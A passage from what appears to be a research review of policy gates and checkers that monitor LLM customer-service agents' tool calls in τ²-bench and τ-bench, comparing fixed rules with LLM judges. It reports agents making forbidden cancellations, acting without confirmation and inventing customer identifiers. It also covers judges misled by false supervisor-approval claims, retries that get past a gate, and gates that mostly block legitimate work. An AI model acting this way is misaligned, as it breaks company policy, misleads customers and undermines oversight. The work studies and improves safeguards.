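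A retry can also be legitimate. In another of Yu and colleagues' episodes, a customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the confirmation had already been used. The agent cited "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule because an agent that keeps retrying can drift from what the customer approved. In this case, though, asking the customer to confirm again might have allowed the booking to go through.

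A gate can also block valid retries by accident. In Reddy and colleagues' test on eight retail tasks, a bug made the gate refuse corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The researchers attribute most of the drop to the bug, though the difference could be chance.

### Refused calls and the scoring program

A gate can work correctly and still get a bad score because the scoring program was written for an agent without one. Reddy and colleagues encountered this problem in τ²-bench. They run the benchmark as a library, so gated and ungated agents use the same code, and they patch it in two places.

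The first patch is in the dispatcher. It passes each proposed call to the gates in a fixed order and stops at the first refusal.

The second patch concerns scoring. After an episode, the benchmark's evaluator takes the recorded actions, runs them again in a fresh copy of the environment and checks the final state. Consider the customer from the first section, with the economy ticket that she may not cancel:

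1. The agent proposes the cancellation, and the gate refuses it.
2. The agent explains the rule, and the episode ends with the booking intact, which is the correct outcome.
3. The recorded actions still include the proposed cancellation.
4. The evaluator runs those actions in a fresh environment that has no gate, so the cancellation succeeds.
5. The evaluator finds a cancelled booking and marks the episode as a failure.

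The mismatch is false because the booking was never cancelled in the real episode. To prevent it, the second patch removes refused calls from the recorded actions before the evaluator runs them. The problem could have affected many episodes, since 83 of the 250 gated episodes with GPT-4o-mini contained at least one refusal. It also biases the results against the gate, because a correct refusal can be scored as a failed task.

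Kang and colleagues inserted PolicyGuard differently. They patched the function that moves the τ²-bench conversation forward one step, at the point where a message passes from the agent to the environment. If the message contains a state-changing call, the language model behind the gate reads the conversation and the policy and decides. If it refuses, the patch:

1. removes the agent's message, including the call, from the trajectory (the recorded sequence of messages and calls),
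2. creates an error message that explains what is missing or what to do next,
3. sends that message to the agent without adding it to the trajectory.

The agent can read the refusal in its message history and try something else. The evaluator has no refused call to run, so the false mismatch doesn't occur.

The drawback is that PolicyGuard's refusals can't be counted from the trajectory. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4, the trajectories contained 136 attempted changes, of which 125 ran. The gate's log contained 247 attempts, and the gate refused 44% of them. ToolGuard leaves its refusals in the trajectory as tool results, so comparing the two gates from trajectories alone would make PolicyGuard look far less strict than it was. Kang and colleagues counted refusals from the log and added one turn per refusal when they compared conversation lengths.

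AgentDojo has a related problem with one attack in its Slack tests, which it scores by the sequence of calls the agent issued, whether or not they ran. The attack asks the agent to invite an outsider, add them to a channel and then remove them. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, Yu and colleagues' gate refused all three calls in 11 episodes, but AgentDojo counted all 11 as successful attacks. The reported attack success rate for the Slack tests was 10.5%, but it was zero when counting only attacks that actually ran.

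### Tests to run before measuring anything

Scripted tool calls can expose most of these faults without a language model acting as the agent, so the tests take little compute and give the same result each time.

1. **With no rules loaded, the system behaves as before.** Send the same calls through the original and the patched software, then compare the messages, databases and scores. Live runs vary too much for this test. On 24 airline tasks where no gate ever refused anything, Reddy and colleagues' success rate still moved from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change within the range of chance.
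2. **Every state-changing tool passes through the gate.** Load a rule that refuses everything, then try each tool by every route open to the agent. The shop in τ²-bench, for example, has seven such tools. PolicyGuard relies on a language model to sort tools into read-only and state-changing, so a tool in the wrong group would skip the check.
3. **A refused call leaves no trace in the state.** Compare the database before and after a refusal, and again after the evaluator has run the recorded actions.
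4. **The scorer handles refusals correctly.** Script an episode in which the gate refuses a forbidden call and the agent then finishes the task properly. It should count as a success.
5. **Each rule can both refuse and allow.** Give every rule one call that it should stop and one that it should let through, for each tool that it covers. This would have caught the "recipient" fault.
6. **The gate fails in the way its developer chose.** Make it crash, make it time out and disconnect its database, then check both the outcome and the log.
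7. **The counts add up.** The number of state-changing calls that the agent proposed should equal the number that ran, plus those that the gate refused and those that the tool itself rejected.

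## Should fixed rules or a language model make the decision?

A gate can use fixed rules, written as ordinary code that checks stated conditions, or a language model that reads the policy and judges each call. Two research groups have compared these designs. The language model clearly beat one set of rules with two of three agents, and it roughly matched another set but was much slower. Much of the difference depends on what evidence each clause of the policy needs and whether the gate can access it.

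A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, so developers can test it thoroughly and trace every refusal to a condition. However, it can only use facts that code can check, such as a date, a count or a status. A language model can also judge whether "my daughter has a fever" is a reason the travel insurance covers. But it may give a different answer when asked again, and text in its input can lead it to a wrong decision.

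The choice between fixed rules and a language model may not matter much once the facts are in a structured form. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) implemented one security policy as logic rules, as hand-written risk scores and thresholds, and as instructions to a language model. All three versions received the same structured facts about the tools and the task, and each classified all 20 scenarios correctly. Twenty scenarios are too few to reveal small differences, but the result suggests that the hard part is collecting the facts and turning company policies, which are usually written in prose, into the right conditions.

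### Compiling a policy into rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand. Yu and colleagues automated most of this work with NOMOS, a compiler that uses a language model while preparing the rules but never during an episode. Each rule names the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds.

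The compiler has four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when ...", choosing from a fixed list of conditions. In an earlier version with free wording, it sometimes wrote rules that blocked the permitted case. This pass runs five times because the output varies.
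3. **Resolve.** Code checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merges duplicates and drops candidates that too few of the five runs produced.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The model turns this into a rule that forbids calling the flight-change function if the cabin is basic economy. The resolve pass confirms that the function exists and that it takes a reservation number, which the condition needs.

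People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them. The three τ²-bench domains have 34 conditions in total, and the compiler only matches them to policy sentences and tools.

Two of the faulty candidates show why the resolve pass is necessary. The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding her user ID from her email address or from her name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got any further. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule using its table of which tools can satisfy each condition.

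The other fault was in the airline rules. The policy requires the customer's "yes" before any change to a booking, but the model also attached this requirement to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission just to check a flight's status. The resolve pass restricts confirmation rules to tools that change state.

In total, the checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail candidates:

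| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Rule demands confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and the compiler cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

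After merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

These percentages cover candidates from five runs, so a single misreading can count up to five times, and the five confirmation faults may well be one mistake that the model made in every run. The percentages are therefore not the share of policy clauses that the model misread. Yu and colleagues give a better idea of how much the checks matter with an ablation that switched them all off for a separate pool of candidates. Without the checks, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could not work. With the checks on, every rule could work. A more capable model still needed checking, because its candidates had two of the same kinds of defect.

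However, the checks only show that a rule can operate, not that it matches the policy. The basic economy rule passed every check, yet it stops customers from changing only their cabin, which another clause of the policy allows. Yu and colleagues also replay the rules over recorded conversations, which can expose some that misfire.

Omissions are harder to notice because the gate does not enforce clauses that the compiler missed and gives no warning about them. The compiler found candidates in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other.

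Language models are known to be weak at translating into formal language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a planning language preserved the original meaning. NOMOS's task of choosing from a list of conditions is probably easier, so these figures do not predict its accuracy.

Formal proof doesn't close this gap either. Sankar and colleagues built a gate in Lean that can repair calls as well as refuse them. It searches for a similar call that preserves the user's intent, then proves that the policy allows it, without using a language model. But the proof covers only the Lean version of the policy, which may differ from the original English.

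### A language model as the judge

PolicyGuard, the gate that Kang and colleagues built, keeps the original English policy in use at every decision. Whenever the agent proposes a state-changing call, a language model receives:

- the call and its arguments,
- the full policy,
- a checklist for that tool,
- the conversation so far, including tool results.

Another language model writes a checklist for each domain in advance. The booking checklist contains limits, such as five passengers per reservation, and steps, such as offering insurance and getting an explicit "yes" after a full summary. The judge marks each item as met or not met and then passes or blocks the call. An unmet item doesn't automatically block the call, because the judge's instructions give the policy text priority over the checklist. When the judge blocks a call, it writes the agent a short message about what is missing.

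The checklists also contain translation errors. Kang and colleagues compared them with the 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that the checklists covered 34 exactly and 8 partially, and omitted the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also listed one free baggage allowance as three bags instead of four.

Having the full policy in the prompt helps make up for such errors. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues removed the policy and had the judge block a call whenever any checklist item was unmet. The agent then succeeded on 28.8% of tasks that required a change, compared with 44.2% in the normal version.

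### PolicyGuard against ToolGuard

Kang and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench four times each with three agents: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge was always the same model as the agent, so a strong judge could not make up for a weak agent. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and in the other 26 it should make a change.

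They also tested ToolGuard without access to the conversation. They therefore describe it as argument-only, although its checks also read the database. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) notes, however, that ToolGuard can use the conversation history.

The table gives pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

| Agent | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
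|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% (+6) | 58% (+12) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% (−14) | 78% (+6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% (−4) | 60% (+12) |

PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from the tasks that called for a refusal. With PolicyGuard, all three agents got all 24 of these right in every attempt. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the number completed in all four attempts rose from 13 to 15 with Sonnet but stayed at 5 with GPT-5.4 and 6 with Gemini. ToolGuard's losses came from these 26 tasks, and with Sonnet the number fell from 13 to 5.

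Fifty tasks leave a lot of uncertainty:

- **GPT-5.4.** The 95% interval for PolicyGuard's 12-point gain runs from 2 to 24 points.
- **Gemini.** The interval for the 12-point gain runs from 0 to 26, so it just includes zero.
- **Sonnet.** Kang and colleagues give no interval for the 6-point gain in pass^4. They ran four more trials and report that average success rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. This is an easier measure to improve, because the agent doesn't have to succeed every time.
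- **PolicyGuard against ToolGuard.** PolicyGuard's 6-point lead with GPT-5.4 has an interval from −4 to 16, which includes zero. Its leads of 20 points with Sonnet and 16 with Gemini have intervals that exclude zero.

Pooling the three agents' results gives stronger evidence. In 20 cases an agent passed a task only with PolicyGuard, and in 5 cases only without it (p = 0.003). But the same 50 tasks appear three times, so the cases are not fully independent. For tasks that required a change, the counts were 7 and 5, which is no evidence of an effect.

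PolicyGuard may help stronger agents less. The gain was 16 points with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 20% without a gate, and 6 points with Sonnet, which scored 72%. Outside the airline, PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by only 0.9 points, from 59.6% to 60.5% in the shop and from 19.3% to 20.2% at the telephone company.

### What the missing conversation shows

In the ablation described earlier, Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a judge that had the policy but no checklist, and no task that required a change succeeded. The policy requires a "yes" from the customer, so blocking every change is reasonable when the judge cannot see one.

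This ablation is strong evidence that the gate needs the conversation, but it doesn't show that the gate has to use a language model to read it. NOMOS uses ordinary code to find the customer's "yes" in her messages. ToolGuard's poor results may therefore be due more to its missing input and the particular checks it ran than to a weakness of fixed rules in general.

A language model can also misjudge a conversation it has read in full. In one task, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment". The Gemini judge blocked the call because this was not the literal response "yes". The agent succeeded in all four attempts without the gate but in only one of four with it. In another task, the judge required a formal offer of insurance after the customer had declined it.

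The judge also made mistakes in the other direction, as with the gift card balance and when it accepted the agent's claim about a flight that didn't exist.

Access to the conversation also gives a dishonest customer a way to influence the judge. Kang and colleagues tested this by having simulated customers falsely claim that a supervisor had already approved their request. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 got all 24 refusal tasks right in all four attempts when customers didn't make this claim, and 21 when they did. Without a gate, the number was 18 in both cases, so PolicyGuard still helped, but less reliably.

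### The cost of each decision

Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard, which uses a language model as a judge, and compared it with their compiled rules, running each on 250 airline episodes. The judge made 347 model calls, one for each proposed change, and the average episode took 74% longer than with the rules. The rules take only microseconds per decision and make no model calls.

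Task success was 47.2% with the judge and 47.6% with the rules. The chance of five successes in a row was 38% with the judge and 32% with the rules. The interval for that 6-point difference runs from −6 to 18, so the judge could have a real advantage that this test was too small to confirm. When Yu and colleagues used a locally run model as the judge, the chance of five successes in a row fell to 16%, significantly lower than with the rules. A company that cannot send customer conversations to an outside provider may therefore have to use a much weaker judge.

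Yu and colleagues, who made these measurements of PolicyGuard, had a rival system to promote, and their version may be slower or weaker than the original. But Kang and colleagues also found that the judge adds a substantial delay in the original. It lengthened the average episode by 13.0 seconds with GPT-5.4 (40% more than with no gate), 19.1 seconds with Sonnet (49%) and 44.8 seconds with Gemini (66%). The increase in Yu and colleagues' test was 85% on the same basis. The number of checks per episode was similar, at 1.4 in their version and 1.3 to 1.6 in the original.

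The difference in cost is smaller. With GPT-5.4, 200 episodes cost $13.08 with PolicyGuard and $10.83 without a gate, or about one extra cent per episode. With the other two agents, ToolGuard was the more expensive gate, although its checks make no model calls. Its Sonnet episodes cost $58.76 in total, compared with $50.26 for PolicyGuard. ToolGuard was probably more expensive because its refusals led to longer conversations, in which the agent itself made more model calls.

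Rules also take work to prepare. NOMOS needed 40 model calls to compile the airline policy, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model. When the policy changes, the company has to compile it again, and someone has to add any conditions the new policy needs. PolicyGuard's judge can use a new policy text immediately, although its checklists also need updating.

### Dividing a policy between them

The evidence that a clause requires is a good guide to which design suits it. Fixed rules are the natural choice for the 24 of the 43 airline requirements that a gate can check without the conversation. These examples come from the airline's policy:

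| Clause | Evidence needed | Suitable decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers per booking | Call arguments | Fixed rule |
| No cabin change after the customer has flown part of the trip | Reservation record | Fixed rule with a lookup |
| The customer says "yes" before a change | Customer's messages | Fixed rule for a plain "yes", language model for other wording |
| Insurance covers the reason for cancelling | Conversation and insurance terms | Language model or staff |
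| No subjective recommendations | Agent's reply | Neither, because there is no tool call to check |

The confirmation clause is the most awkward to check. Code can find a "yes", but the policy also requires the agent to list the details of the action first. Yu and colleagues left that requirement out of their hand-written checker because they considered it impossible to check by machine. A language model could attempt it. The company can rewrite the clause to specify whether one "yes" covers several changes, so that question shouldn't be left to either design.

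A gate on state-changing calls is poorly suited to policies that depend heavily on the order of steps, whether fixed rules or a language model makes the decision. Kang and colleagues found that order matters for 54% of the requirements at τ²-bench's telephone company, but for less than 5% at the airline or the shop. The telephone company's agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, often without making any state-changing call itself.

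*PolicyGuide* describes a system for such cases. A language model tracks how far each request has progressed through a flowchart of the policy, then gives the agent its next step. On the telephone tasks, pass^4 was 19.3% with no gate, 20.2% with PolicyGuard and 61.4% with this guidance. But the system does not strictly enforce the policy, because the software intercepts only the first unauthorized call after each customer message. An agent that immediately repeats the call can get it through, so fixed rules on the final call would still be worth having.

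A hybrid gate can run the fixed rules first and treat their refusals as final. A language model then checks the remaining calls only against clauses the rules don't cover, and sends unclear cases to staff. Running the rules first would also mean fewer checks by the model. In Yu and colleagues' gated airline runs, the rules refused about two-thirds of the attempted changes, so a language model placed after them would have had to check only the remaining third.

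*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns agents that improve themselves, states the same priority as a principle: "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." With this order of priority, someone who misleads the model still cannot get a call past the rules.

*VEPA* (2026) instead gives a language model the formal rules as reference material and lets it decide whether they apply. This could help a customer when a rule is too broad, such as the one that blocks all changes to basic economy bookings. But a misled model could also set aside a rule that should apply.

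Requiring approval from both the rules and the model catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose the rules miss 20% of violations and wrongly refuse 2% of permitted calls, while the model misses 10% and wrongly refuses 5%. If their errors are independent, the combined gate misses 2% of violations and wrongly refuses 6.9% of permitted calls. In practice the errors may overlap, for example when the rules and the model's instructions omit the same policy clause.

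*AgentTrust* (2026) reports this trade-off in a working system. A language model reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked, which cut the rate of missed attacks roughly tenfold but raised the rate of false alarms. Many of the false alarms arose because the model was cautious when it lacked context, such as the project's own policy, so supplying that context could reduce them. *AgentTrust* also proposes letting the model override the rules only when they give an uncertain result.

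## Does stopping forbidden actions help or hurt the task?

Published results are mixed. When Reddy and colleagues refused an airline agent's forbidden calls, its success rate rose by 12 points. When Sah and colleagues put a checker in front of two other agents, success barely changed, token use at least doubled, and very few episodes were both successful and free of violations. These findings are compatible because a refusal can turn a failure into a success only if the forbidden action would have made the task fail. In Sah and colleagues' tests, most successes came despite a violation.

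### Four gates at the airline

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, five times each. Without gates, the model succeeded in 74 of 250 episodes (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. With the four gates, the model succeeded in 105 episodes (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2).

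They then repeated the comparison with 15 new random seeds per task, or 750 episodes for each version of the agent. Success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points, so the original result is unlikely to have been luck. But the tasks were the same 50, and the researchers had no separate set for testing the finished gates, so it is still unknown how well the gates would work on new requests.

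The gates also made the agent more consistent. With them, it solved 13 of the 50 tasks in all five attempts, compared with 4 without them.

If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in the tasks where a gate refused something. It did, both with GPT-4o-mini and in a smaller test with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model:

| Agent | Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change (points) |
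|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 with a refusal | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 without a refusal | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 with a refusal | 33.3% | 66.7% | +33.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 without a refusal | 76.9% | 74.4% | −2.5 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the 19.2-point gain has an interval of 6.9 to 33.1. The 5.0-point change has an interval of −5.0 to 14.2, which includes zero. Of the 31 extra successes, 25 came from the tasks with a refusal. Even with the gates, the agent failed about two-thirds of its attempts at those tasks.

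With the gates, GPT-5.2's overall success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has repeated the test, so Reddy and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The gates refused at least one action in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 episodes, compared with 83 for GPT-4o-mini. On the tasks where the gates intervened, GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because it was better at finding an alternative after a refusal, but its results worsened on three of those tasks.

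Repeating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt might have produced some of the gain, but the researchers did not test this. Repetition would probably not help when the agent knows the rule but has the wrong facts. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

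### One precise gate and one poor one

Reddy and colleagues also audited the individual gates. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution does not include the refused call. They then removed one gate at a time from a set of five. This set included a gate for basic economy tickets that they had left out of the main test.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success when removed (points) |
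|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, but the set of four gates that included it still raised success by 12 points. An overall improvement can therefore hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

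The audit may overcount the errors made by the gate that requires the agent to read a record before changing it. If the agent proposes the right change before reading the booking, the gate is right to stop it, but the audit counts the refusal as an error because the reference solution makes the same change later.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate because it was the only one whose removal lowered success. That drop was only 2 points, which is weak evidence because a change that small may be mostly chance. Removing the passenger-count gate raised success by 4 points, although all nine of its refusals were correct and are unlikely to have lowered success that much. A better reason to credit the cancellation gate is that it made half of all the audited refusals, all of them correct, and stopped the false cancellation claim.

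### Tools that already enforce the policy

Reddy and colleagues use the term policy-permissive for tools that do not check the rules, such as the airline's cancellation function. The functions in τ²-bench's shop are often self-enforcing, meaning they check the rules themselves. The shop's cancellation function, for example, checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, the function warns the agent with an error and leaves the order unchanged.

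A gate in front of a self-enforcing tool mostly repeats a check the tool would have made anyway, so it makes sense that gates brought no gain in the small retail test described earlier.

Reddy and colleagues ran another control on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of how accurately models call functions. They used a gate that checks calls against the tools' definitions. The gate refused nothing in 200 test cases, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. The mistakes were mainly calls in the wrong order or with the wrong state, and bad calls usually returned an error.

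A short formula shows when correct refusals affect the success rate. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the gate refuses a forbidden call. Let $a$ be the success rate that those episodes would have had if the call had run, and $r$ their success rate after the refusal. Then

$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,(r - a)$$

The answer depends on what the forbidden call would have done:

- **It leaves the database in the wrong state.** A forbidden cancellation cannot be undone, so $a$ is zero. The refusal cannot lower the success rate, and it raises the rate whenever the agent recovers.
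- **The tool would have rejected it anyway.** The agent receives an error in both cases, so $r$ and $a$ are about equal and the gate changes little.
- **It makes the right change but skips a required step.** An agent might change an order exactly as the customer wants without asking for confirmation first. The final database is correct, so $a$ can be high, and a refusal is more likely to lower the success rate than to raise it. The refusal can still turn an unsafe success into a safe one.

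The formula leaves out wrong refusals, which add a separate loss.

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark where gates could raise success but did not find one. Such a benchmark would need structured tool calls, permissive tools, rules that code can check against the database, scoring based on the final state, and tasks that lead agents to break the rules. WorkBench, a simulated workplace, came closest. They wrote five gates for it, but only one ever fired in a trial because the tasks rarely lead agents to break the rules.

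The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In the same run, it was 12.4 points over all 50 airline tasks but 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because this kind of failure was common in them. A company's own gain will probably depend on the share of its requests that lead the agent to attempt a forbidden change, which may be small for many companies.

### The same kind of gate in an airline and a shop

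Yu and colleagues tested rules compiled by NOMOS in both settings, with the same open model as the agent. They ran 250 airline and 456 retail episodes with the gate, and the same number of each without it.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed state-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among them | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
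| Calls refused by the gate | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Success rate | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe success rate | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline tests, the gated agent made only a third as many changes as the ungated agent, so its low violation rate doesn't show whether it also stopped making useful ones. The success rate is a better guide to that, and it rose.

The retail result does not have this problem. Violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of executed calls, while the number of calls fell by only 5%. The gated agent proposed more changes than the ungated one (790 versus 611). Since 84% of the refusals were for a missing confirmation, the agent probably often asked the customer to confirm and then proposed the same change again.

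Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the rules. Of the 40 in retail, 21 broke clauses the compiler had missed, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 lacked a proper confirmation, mainly because the compiled rule did not cover changes to a customer's address. In the other 5, the agent had not looked up the order first.

The effect on success is less certain than the effect on violations. On airline tasks, success rose by 8.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 18.0. The chance of succeeding two, three or four times in a row rose by 13 to 14 points, and those intervals exclude zero. The chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20% to 32%, but the interval for that gain includes zero. Yu and colleagues did not adjust for testing several values of k, the number of successes in a row. The airline gain agrees in direction with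 the replicated result from Reddy and colleagues, and that agreement is stronger evidence than any single interval here. On retail tasks, success fell by 2.2 points, with an interval from −7.9 to 3.5.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. Many of the airline violations, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket, left the wrong final state. Most of the violations in successful retail episodes were second changes made after only one "yes", which the scoring program does not penalize. The gate could therefore do little to raise retail success, although it did raise safe success under the stricter reading of the confirmation rule.

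The mix of tasks probably matters too. In about half of the airline tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, so a gate that keeps the booking unchanged preserves the correct outcome in those tasks. A retail agent more often has to complete a change, so it needs a permitted way to continue after the gate blocks an action.

### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues ran every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench three times with each combination of two open models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three agent designs, for 2,970 episodes in total. In the plain design, the model proposes an action and the software runs it. In the second design, called Triad, the same model also acts as a planner that chooses the next step and a checker that can reject the proposed action. The third design, Triad-Safety, adds the policy's rules to the checker's instructions.

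The checker is therefore no more capable than the agent it supervises. It also judges every action, including replies to the customer, while the gates in the other two studies act only on tool calls.

| Model and domain | Measure | Plain | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Success | 22.7% | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| | Safe success | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Success | 21.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% |
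| | Safe success | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Success | 28.7% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| | Safe success | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Success | 4.9% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| | Safe success | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four settings. Dantas and colleagues list this finding in their review as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but these numbers don't support that description. The checkers raised safe success little, if at all, and overall success stayed within about 3 points of the plain agent's.

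The checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, but the policy rules added little. On the airline tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, Triad-Safety used 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent and raised the average number of model calls per episode from 11.6 to 25.0. Triad, whose checker had no policy rules, used 2.7 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens therefore came from running a planner and a checker throughout the conversation, which a gate made of fixed rules would avoid.

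### What the 94% measures

The introduction and conclusion describe the study's best-known figure, 94%, as a share of episodes. The abstract describes it as a share of non-compliant actions, as does the version of the abstract that Sah and colleagues published with the ACM CAIS 2026 conference. None of the results tables contains the figure. The detailed text gives 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail and defines it as the chance that the checker intercepts a non-compliant proposal.

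The share of proposals is the more plausible reading. The table of interventions lists 157 for Triad-Safety across the 345 episodes in that setting, so at most 46% of episodes had one.

The interception rate per proposal can also be high even when every episode contains a violation. If the checker blocks a forbidden call three times and then accepts it by default when the agent tries again, the rate is 75% even though the checker didn't prevent the violation.

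A larger problem is that the rate seems to leave out the most common violation. The audit found that agents often made up identifiers instead of getting them from the customer or a tool. In one retail episode, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted these details and that the episode counted as a success.

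Their table shows violations of this kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes across all three designs. Even if every episode in the other two designs had one, so did at least 280 of the 345 Triad-Safety episodes. For the checker to have caught 94% of these violations and still missed that many, it would have needed more than 4,000 rejections in this setting alone. The whole study recorded only 2,414 runs of rejections, and over 95% of those runs contained a single rejection.

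The checker's published instructions may explain why it missed them. The checker is required to approve every tool that searches for data, including the one the agent used to look up "John Doe", because the agent needs those tools to identify the customer. Sah and colleagues propose instead a fixed rule that would reject any identifier that had not appeared earlier in the session.

The audit may also be too strict. The paper's detailed example of a good recovery comes from GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on the airline tasks. The checker stops an invalid refund, the agent explains the policy and hands the customer to a human, and the episode scores as a success. But the table lists a safe success rate of exactly zero for that setting. Either the audit found a violation in this episode, or it came from a run the table doesn't include.

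### Did refusals stop the agents from recovering?

Agents recovered after blocked actions in 21% of cases at best and almost never at worst, according to the abstract. But these agents rarely succeeded overall, so the low recovery rates don't show that refusals ruined most episodes. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B recovered in 20.9% of cases on airline tasks, compared with an overall success rate of 23.3%, and in 17.4% of cases on retail tasks, compared with 21.5%. GLM-4-9B's recovery rates were also close to its overall success rates, within 2 percentage points.

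The near-zero rates come from a separate measure of recovery after safety rejections in retail. The GPT-OSS-20B figure is based on three rejections, none of which led to success.

Across all episodes that had a checker, the success rate was 21.3% with no rejection or tool error, 18.7% with only a rejection, 13.1% with only a tool error and 7.7% with both. The success rate was only 2.6 points lower in episodes with just a rejection than in those with neither, even though rejections were probably more common in episodes that were already going wrong. The gap was much larger, at 8.2 points, for episodes with just a tool error.

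Dantas and colleagues suggest why refusals might still do lasting damage. A refusal may put the model in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake leads to situations even less like its training. In the worst case, the number of mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. They present this as an untested hypothesis. The small penalty for a single refusal gives it little support so far, but most of these episodes were short and few contained a long series of refusals.

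### Why the studies reached different results

| | Reddy and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Sah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o-mini | Open model, 26 billion parameters | GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B |
| Checker | Four hand-written rules | Compiled rules | The same model as the agent |
| Common violations | Forbidden changes to bookings | Changes without confirmation, forbidden cancellations | Invented identifiers, changes without confirmation |
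| Repeated refusals | Gate keeps refusing | Gate keeps refusing | Checker accepts after three |
| Change in success (points) | +12.4 | +8.4 airline, −2.2 retail | −3.4 to +2.6 |

Much of the difference in safe success comes from how each group defined a violation. An agent can invent an identifier and still leave the database correct, which Yu and colleagues count as both a success and a violation. The other two groups did not count invented identifiers as a separate violation. Before Yu and colleagues added any gate, 32.4% of airline episodes and 41.0% of retail episodes were safe successes by their rules.

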